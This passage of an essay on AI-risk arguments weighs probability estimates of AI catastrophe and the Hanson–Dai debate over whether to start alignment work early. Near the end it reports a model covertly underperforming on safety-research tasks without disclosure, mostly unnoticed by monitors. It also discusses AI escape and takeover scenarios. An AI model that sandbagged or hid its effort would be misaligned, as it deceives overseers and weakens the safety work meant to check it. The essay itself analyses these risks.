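Carlsmith rounded this to about 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit the premises exactly. He considered the figures very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to over 10%.

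In an appendix he reversed the argument by listing six ways things could be fine, any one of which is enough. For example, people might not be able to build such AIs, or might have no strong incentive to. The chance that at least one of the six happens is about 95%, which is the same estimate in disjunctive form. He also shortened the catastrophe argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%.

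In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead gave a long list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, the world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to make things good, researchers have to solve technical alignment in time, and the organizations that build AGI have to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Because many separate failures could each lead to ruin, he called ruin disjunctive and put its probability at over 90% within our lifetimes.

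Soares acknowledged that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competently humanity handles AI. Suppose there were three conditions, each with a 50% chance. If they were independent, all three would hold 12.5% of the time, but if competence decided all of them, they would all hold 50% of the time. He accepted that survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances. He also accepted that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, a chance he thought was small.

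A commenter noticed that the list leaves out a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares took this as nearly certain, whereas Carlsmith gave the step from large-scale damage to complete loss of power only 40%. Disagreements like this explain the gap between the 5% and 90% estimates far better than whether the argument is called "conjunctive" or "disjunctive".

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but reaches much more varied results. It describes four ways humanity could survive for thousands of years. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AIs do appear, their goals could keep them from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper evaluates each possibility assuming the earlier ones fail, and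 readers should evaluate Dai's reasons the same way.

If each of the four ways to survive has a 50% chance, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it rises to 66%, and at 90% each it falls to 0.01%. The paper mistakenly applies the 6,561-fold difference between the last two figures to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues thought this approach forces optimists to explain how humanity will survive, instead of just calling stories of destruction speculative. That seems fair, but the result depends on how finely someone divides up survival. Adding a fifth way to survive, also at 50%, would cut the chance of destruction to about 3%, even if it wasn't really distinct from the other four.

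The risk also depends on the number of AI projects. A LessWrong writer split the danger from the first AGI project into four steps: the AI has goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers fail to align it (25%), it gets access to real-world resources (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). The risk within a project is conjunctive because all four steps have to happen, and the probabilities multiply to 5.25%. The risk across projects is disjunctive because humanity has to get through every later project as well, and the writer estimated the total at about 25%. Between five and six independent projects with the same odds would be enough to reach that figure, but the writer expected many more projects, with highly correlated outcomes and odds that improve as people get better at alignment.

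### Errors in both directions

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one, even when the detailed story is just one way the vaguer one could happen. This is called the conjunction fallacy. In an example from Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, Kamala Harris becoming the next US president was at least as likely as Joe Biden being removed from office and Harris then becoming president, because she could also have become president by winning an election.

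Critics have made a similar complaint about the details of AI takeover stories. Sotala agreed, and replied by offering alternatives for each part of the story. For instance, an AI wouldn't have to escape from its makers. They might release it to make money or because they trusted it too much, or it might stay formally confined while a company followed all its advice. This is a sound reply, because "the AI gains autonomy somehow" is more likely than "the AI escapes".

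But listing alternatives can also cause an error, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone spells out its possible causes than when they judge it as a whole. A traveller asked separately about storms, strikes, engine faults and missing crew may think a delay more likely than one asked only whether the flight will be late. A list of thirty sources of AI risk could have the same effect, especially when some of them overlap.

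Long chains of premises can push estimates too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

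Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid in itself, but people go wrong when they treat optional stages as necessary or fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had happened. A candidate who has won four stages, for example, is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, thought that even people who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates far enough.

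Adding up Dai's reasons can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. The earlier figure of 33% for a reason with five premises is too low if those premises tend to be true together. Four such reasons would give a total of 80% if they were independent, but they share a premise, so assuming independence overstates the total. These errors won't reliably cancel out. It is safer to first estimate the probability of the shared premise, that people will deploy very capable AIs without value alignment, and then estimate the probability of at least one of the harms if they do.

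## From risk to urgency: when early work beats waiting

A danger can be real without giving anyone a reason to work on it this year. Each alternative in Dai's disjunctive argument supports urgency only if three claims are all true: the problem is real, work done now would help with it, and later work could not do the same job.

The extra conditions can shrink an estimate considerably. The previous section used an invented 45% chance that at least one of the four reasons holds. If early work helps in half of those cases, and later work can't replace it in 40% of the cases where it helps, the chance that acting now makes the difference is 9%. Given the stakes, 9% may be enough to justify acting now, but someone who argues from the 45% has left out both conditions.

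Hanson made a similar complaint about Christiano's argument for danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he granted that it didn't rely on foom, but he saw nothing in it that required people to start work far in advance.

Dai built timing into most of his reasons. He wrote that aligned AIs that start late could be at a disadvantage, that AIs' share of the economy could grow quickly, and that superintelligence could arrive early. The property reason is the only one for which he gave no grounds to think that later work would come too late. When to start depends on the deadline, but also on how long the work takes and whether more money could shorten it.

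### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson argued for waiting, briefly in the comments under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* and more fully in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). A million dollars saved today at 5% a year after inflation grows to about $2.65 million in twenty years, and by then people will also know far more about the systems they want to control. He treated foom as an exception because it would come with so little visible warning.

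In the 2022 essay, Hanson described a future in which AI spreads much as energy and transport technologies did. Many competing suppliers sell similar systems, abilities improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut it off, but owners already face coups by human managers and have ways of dealing with them. Hanson also thought that controlling past systems had usually required detailed knowledge of how they did concrete tasks, which nobody can have far in advance.

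Hanson gave AI Impacts a more vivid version of the argument, comparing early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Founding a field of nuclear-conflict studies then would have been crazy, because a field is worth building only when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build. The comparison is good if AGI is centuries away but poor if it is twenty years away, so the argument depends mostly on Hanson's forecast.

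He also thought that if the public heard warnings long before the problem was acute, it might learn to ignore them. He wanted a few people to keep watch and tell everyone else if they saw signs of trouble, but he objected to calls for much more than that, since people in most research areas call for more funding for their own area. Dai answered that he took no money for his own work, apart from some informal prizes, and that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's research.

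### Work that money can't hurry

One commenter on Hanson's side of the discussion argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and that alignment doesn't seem to need a set amount of time regardless of resources. Several replies disputed that claim.

Dai asked who could add to future resources by waiting. Researchers can't increase the number of future researchers by not working today. A funder can save money, but plenty is likely to be available anyway once the warning signs are clear, and turning money into qualified people will probably be as hard then as it was in 2019. Hanson had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that if nobody can move any resources, there is nothing to discuss. He had a point, but funders can spend money on training people, which takes years, so a shortage of talent is a reason to spend some of it early.

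Other commenters argued that some problems need serial time, which adding people can't shorten. One noted that a thousandfold increase in resources hadn't made various sciences progress a thousand times faster. Another thought that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have found general relativity fifty times as fast as one. Software managers know that extra people can shorten a project, but only within limits. Communications of the ACM (2019) discussed this milder claim as the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem.

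A commenter with software in mind guessed that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Going from 10 people to 100 doubles the logarithm, so it buys only what doubling the time would buy. (The formula also gives a lone programmer an output of zero, so nobody should lean on it too heavily.)

Whether early work beats waiting can depend on the formula used to measure progress. Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers a year for thirty years, or can invest the first twenty years' money at 5% and spend everything in the last ten. The first plan buys 3,000 person-years of work and the second about 4,300, so if only the total matters, waiting gets over 40% more done. Under the commenter's formula, with logarithms to base 10, steady work produces 30 × 2 = 60 units of progress, while 430 people working for ten years produce about 26, less than half as much.

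The logarithm is a poor model when separate small teams are all looking for a single breakthrough, because each team has its own chance of finding it. The comments gave public-key encryption as an example of this kind of problem and the Moon landing as a contrast. If each team independently has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten teams and 64% with fifty, so a large late push could work well.

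Dai thought alignment raised philosophical questions that might take a century or more to answer. This argument from philosophical difficulty supports starting early even if AGI is a century away. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would be much use, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the systems looked like. Dai asked why philosophical work couldn't complement that later work.

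Dai's argument works only if the time needed to solve the philosophical problems falls within a certain range. If AGI is a hundred years away, and the alternative to starting now is to wait for a clear ten-year warning, then starting now makes the difference only if the philosophy takes between ten and a hundred years. If it takes five, people can wait, and if it takes three hundred, starting now isn't enough. If AGI is only ten years away, starting now gives people no more time than the warning would. So philosophical difficulty is a better argument for early research when AGI is distant than when it is close. When AGI is close, the difficulty is instead a reason to slow AI down, and in a later forum discussion another user understood Dai's "plan A" to be an AI pause.

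Philosophers have been slow to start. Six years after publishing a list of alignment problems for them, Dai had received a few friendly comments and knew of no concrete follow-ups. He could name only one professional philosopher who worked as an alignment researcher or directly with them. Elsewhere, Dai wrote that problems about the right way to reflect on values seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can make progress. The result would have to be convincing enough that everyone ended up agreeing with it, and it is hard to see how anyone could schedule such a breakthrough.

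### How much warning is enough

Dai asked Hanson how likely AGI would have to be in the next decade or two before substantial alignment work became worthwhile. A small example shows what such a threshold depends on.

Suppose that work begun now has a 40% chance of solving the problem. Work begun after clear signs of trouble is better funded and better informed, so it has a 60% chance if the warning time, the time between those signs and the point when nobody can fix the problem, is long enough. If the warning time is too short, late work has no chance. If the probability of too little warning is *p*, waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − *p*), which is above 40% only if *p* is below one third.

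At a *p* of 10%, waiting has a 54% chance of success, compared with 40% for early work. At a *p* of 50%, waiting has only a 30% chance, so early work is better. The threshold depends on the other numbers. If late work would succeed 80% of the time, waiting is better until *p* reaches 50%. If early work would succeed 55% of the time and late work 60%, waiting is better only when *p* is below about 8%. In practice, early work can also leave behind trained people and partial results that improve the odds of a later push, which favours doing some of each instead of making the all-or-nothing choice in the example.

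One commenter thought the speed of AI progress mattered less than whether people could move a lot of resources after substantial warning. Even fast change leaves room to wait if the signs come early enough. That seems right, but slow change doesn't guarantee a usable warning. Another commenter imagined AI sidelining people over years. In that scenario, nobody could stop it because those years weren't enough to solve alignment from scratch and the incentives to keep using AI were too strong.

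A funder also has to consider what other funders will do. Another comment supposed that foom and a slower transition were equally likely, and that accumulating evidence would bring in ten times as much funding in the slower case. On those assumptions, money spent today should go to preparing for foom, because more reluctant funders will take care of the slower scenario later. This is awkward for Dai because it accepts urgency but moves the money away from the scenarios his list is about. His best reply is the one he gave Hanson about talent, that later money won't take care of the slower scenario if it can't buy qualified researchers in time. The comment also assumes that people can prepare usefully for foom.

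### The forecasts of 2019, seven years on

The chance of too little warning depends a lot on how close AGI is, and this is the most dated part of the exchange. Hanson wrote in 2019 that AGI "isn't remotely close". Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a roughly 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called those predictions crazy and extreme, and said he would happily bet against them.

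Hanson argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that continuing the trend put full AGI a long way off. He also gave AI Impacts a more general argument. If AGI is two centuries away on average and is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance is half a percent a year, or about 5% over ten years and 10% over twenty. He thought even this was too high, because progress comes mostly in small steps and people could roughly tell that AGI wasn't close.

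He had bet on such things before, and seems to have been right at least once. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, he staked $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of US income, then 58%, wouldn't fall below 40% by 2025. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues gave a figure of around 60%, which suggests that the share stayed well above 40%. He also offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, wouldn't rise above 5% by 2025, but nobody took the bet.

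A little over two of Christiano's ten years remain, and human labour is clearly not obsolete. But AI can now do far more than anyone would have expected from a forecast of a century or longer. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gave an example in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. An OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane. Even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, which Barak took as clear evidence that the model could make and carry out long-term plans. Most jobs include work that is harder to check than mathematics, but Hanson's claim that AGI isn't remotely close is now very difficult to defend.

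Job statistics might show AI progress too late to act on it. Hanson wanted people to track the automation of US jobs as a possible proxy for that progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), thought superhuman intelligence would probably arrive before human-level AI had finished spreading through the economy. He reasoned that in many fields AI had gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the remaining gap to the top geniuses was smaller. If he is right, employment figures could still look fairly ordinary when the time to prepare runs out.

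*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 restatement of Hanson's position, in which he expected the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. Even on this forecast, the transition would take about as long as the ten-year warning that Dai considered hopelessly short. So Hanson and Dai disagreed about how fast alignment work can go as well as when AGI will come, and a better forecast wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

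### What people can leave to AI researchers

The possibility that AI could do alignment research is a better argument for waiting than the interest earned on savings. If AI can do this research, a late push could be far larger than anything the 2019 discussion considered. Thousands of copies could try separate approaches, and faster thinking could shorten even the work that must be done in sequence.

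*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of progress squeezed into a decade and asks which of the resulting challenges people can defer to aligned superintelligence. Challenges that arise early, or whose window of opportunity closes early, are poor candidates for deferral. Alignment is an obvious example, because people can't hand work to an aligned superintelligence until they have aligned one. They could still leave much of the alignment work to weaker AIs before then.

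How much that would speed things up depends on bottlenecks. In a July note on research productivity, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, used a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta} \, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code produced, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time spent coding. If coding takes half the time and AI multiplies the code by 16 while everything else stays the same, output rises only fourfold. If coding takes 30% of the time, output rises about 2.3 times. A safety project that is mostly deciding what to test and whether to believe the result would therefore gain less than a capabilities project that is mostly engineering.

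AI models that do research may also hold back on safety work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. There is no reason to think that ratio holds for all research, but if it did, safety work would move at five eighths the speed of capabilities work. The model didn't disclose that it was making less effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

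However, poor research is harder to notice than the poor scheduling in Hanson's taxi example, because stranded passengers complain and nobody complains about an experiment that went worse than it could have. People need reliable ways to check alignment research before they can safely leave it to AI researchers.

### Agreements and side effects

Coordination, which isn't one of Dai's four reasons, takes a long time to arrange, and last-minute spending can't speed it up much. For example, many people now call for an AI pause, but Barak warned that verifying one could be very hard. Inspectors might have to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, and a developer might disguise training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Barak wanted research into verification methods so that a verified pause would at least be an option. If governments start this research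 only when they want to pause, they will have to choose between an unverified pause and no pause.

Barak also doubted that people would use extra time well. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he feared that AI might look more like climate change to them, with diffuse effects and many political disputes. Dai was gloomier, and in 2020 had asked Ngo whether the COVID-19 disaster didn't make him more pessimistic about what people would do once a problem became apparent.

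Acting early can also do harm, because a measure against one bad scenario can make another worse. Barak's main example was the choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder but concentrates power. Distributing them widely has the opposite effects. Even a pause could entrench the leading AI companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons.

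Dai's reasons can conflict in the same way. Letting AIs own property, as Assadi proposed, might give them a reason to respect human property, but it would also help them gain a larger share of the economy. If everyone relied on a few carefully tested AI advisers, people might be safer from outside manipulation but more exposed to any fault in those advisers. Technical alignment work has less of this problem. Barak put it first among the directions that would be good in most cases, and it bears on the premise that all four of Dai's reasons share.
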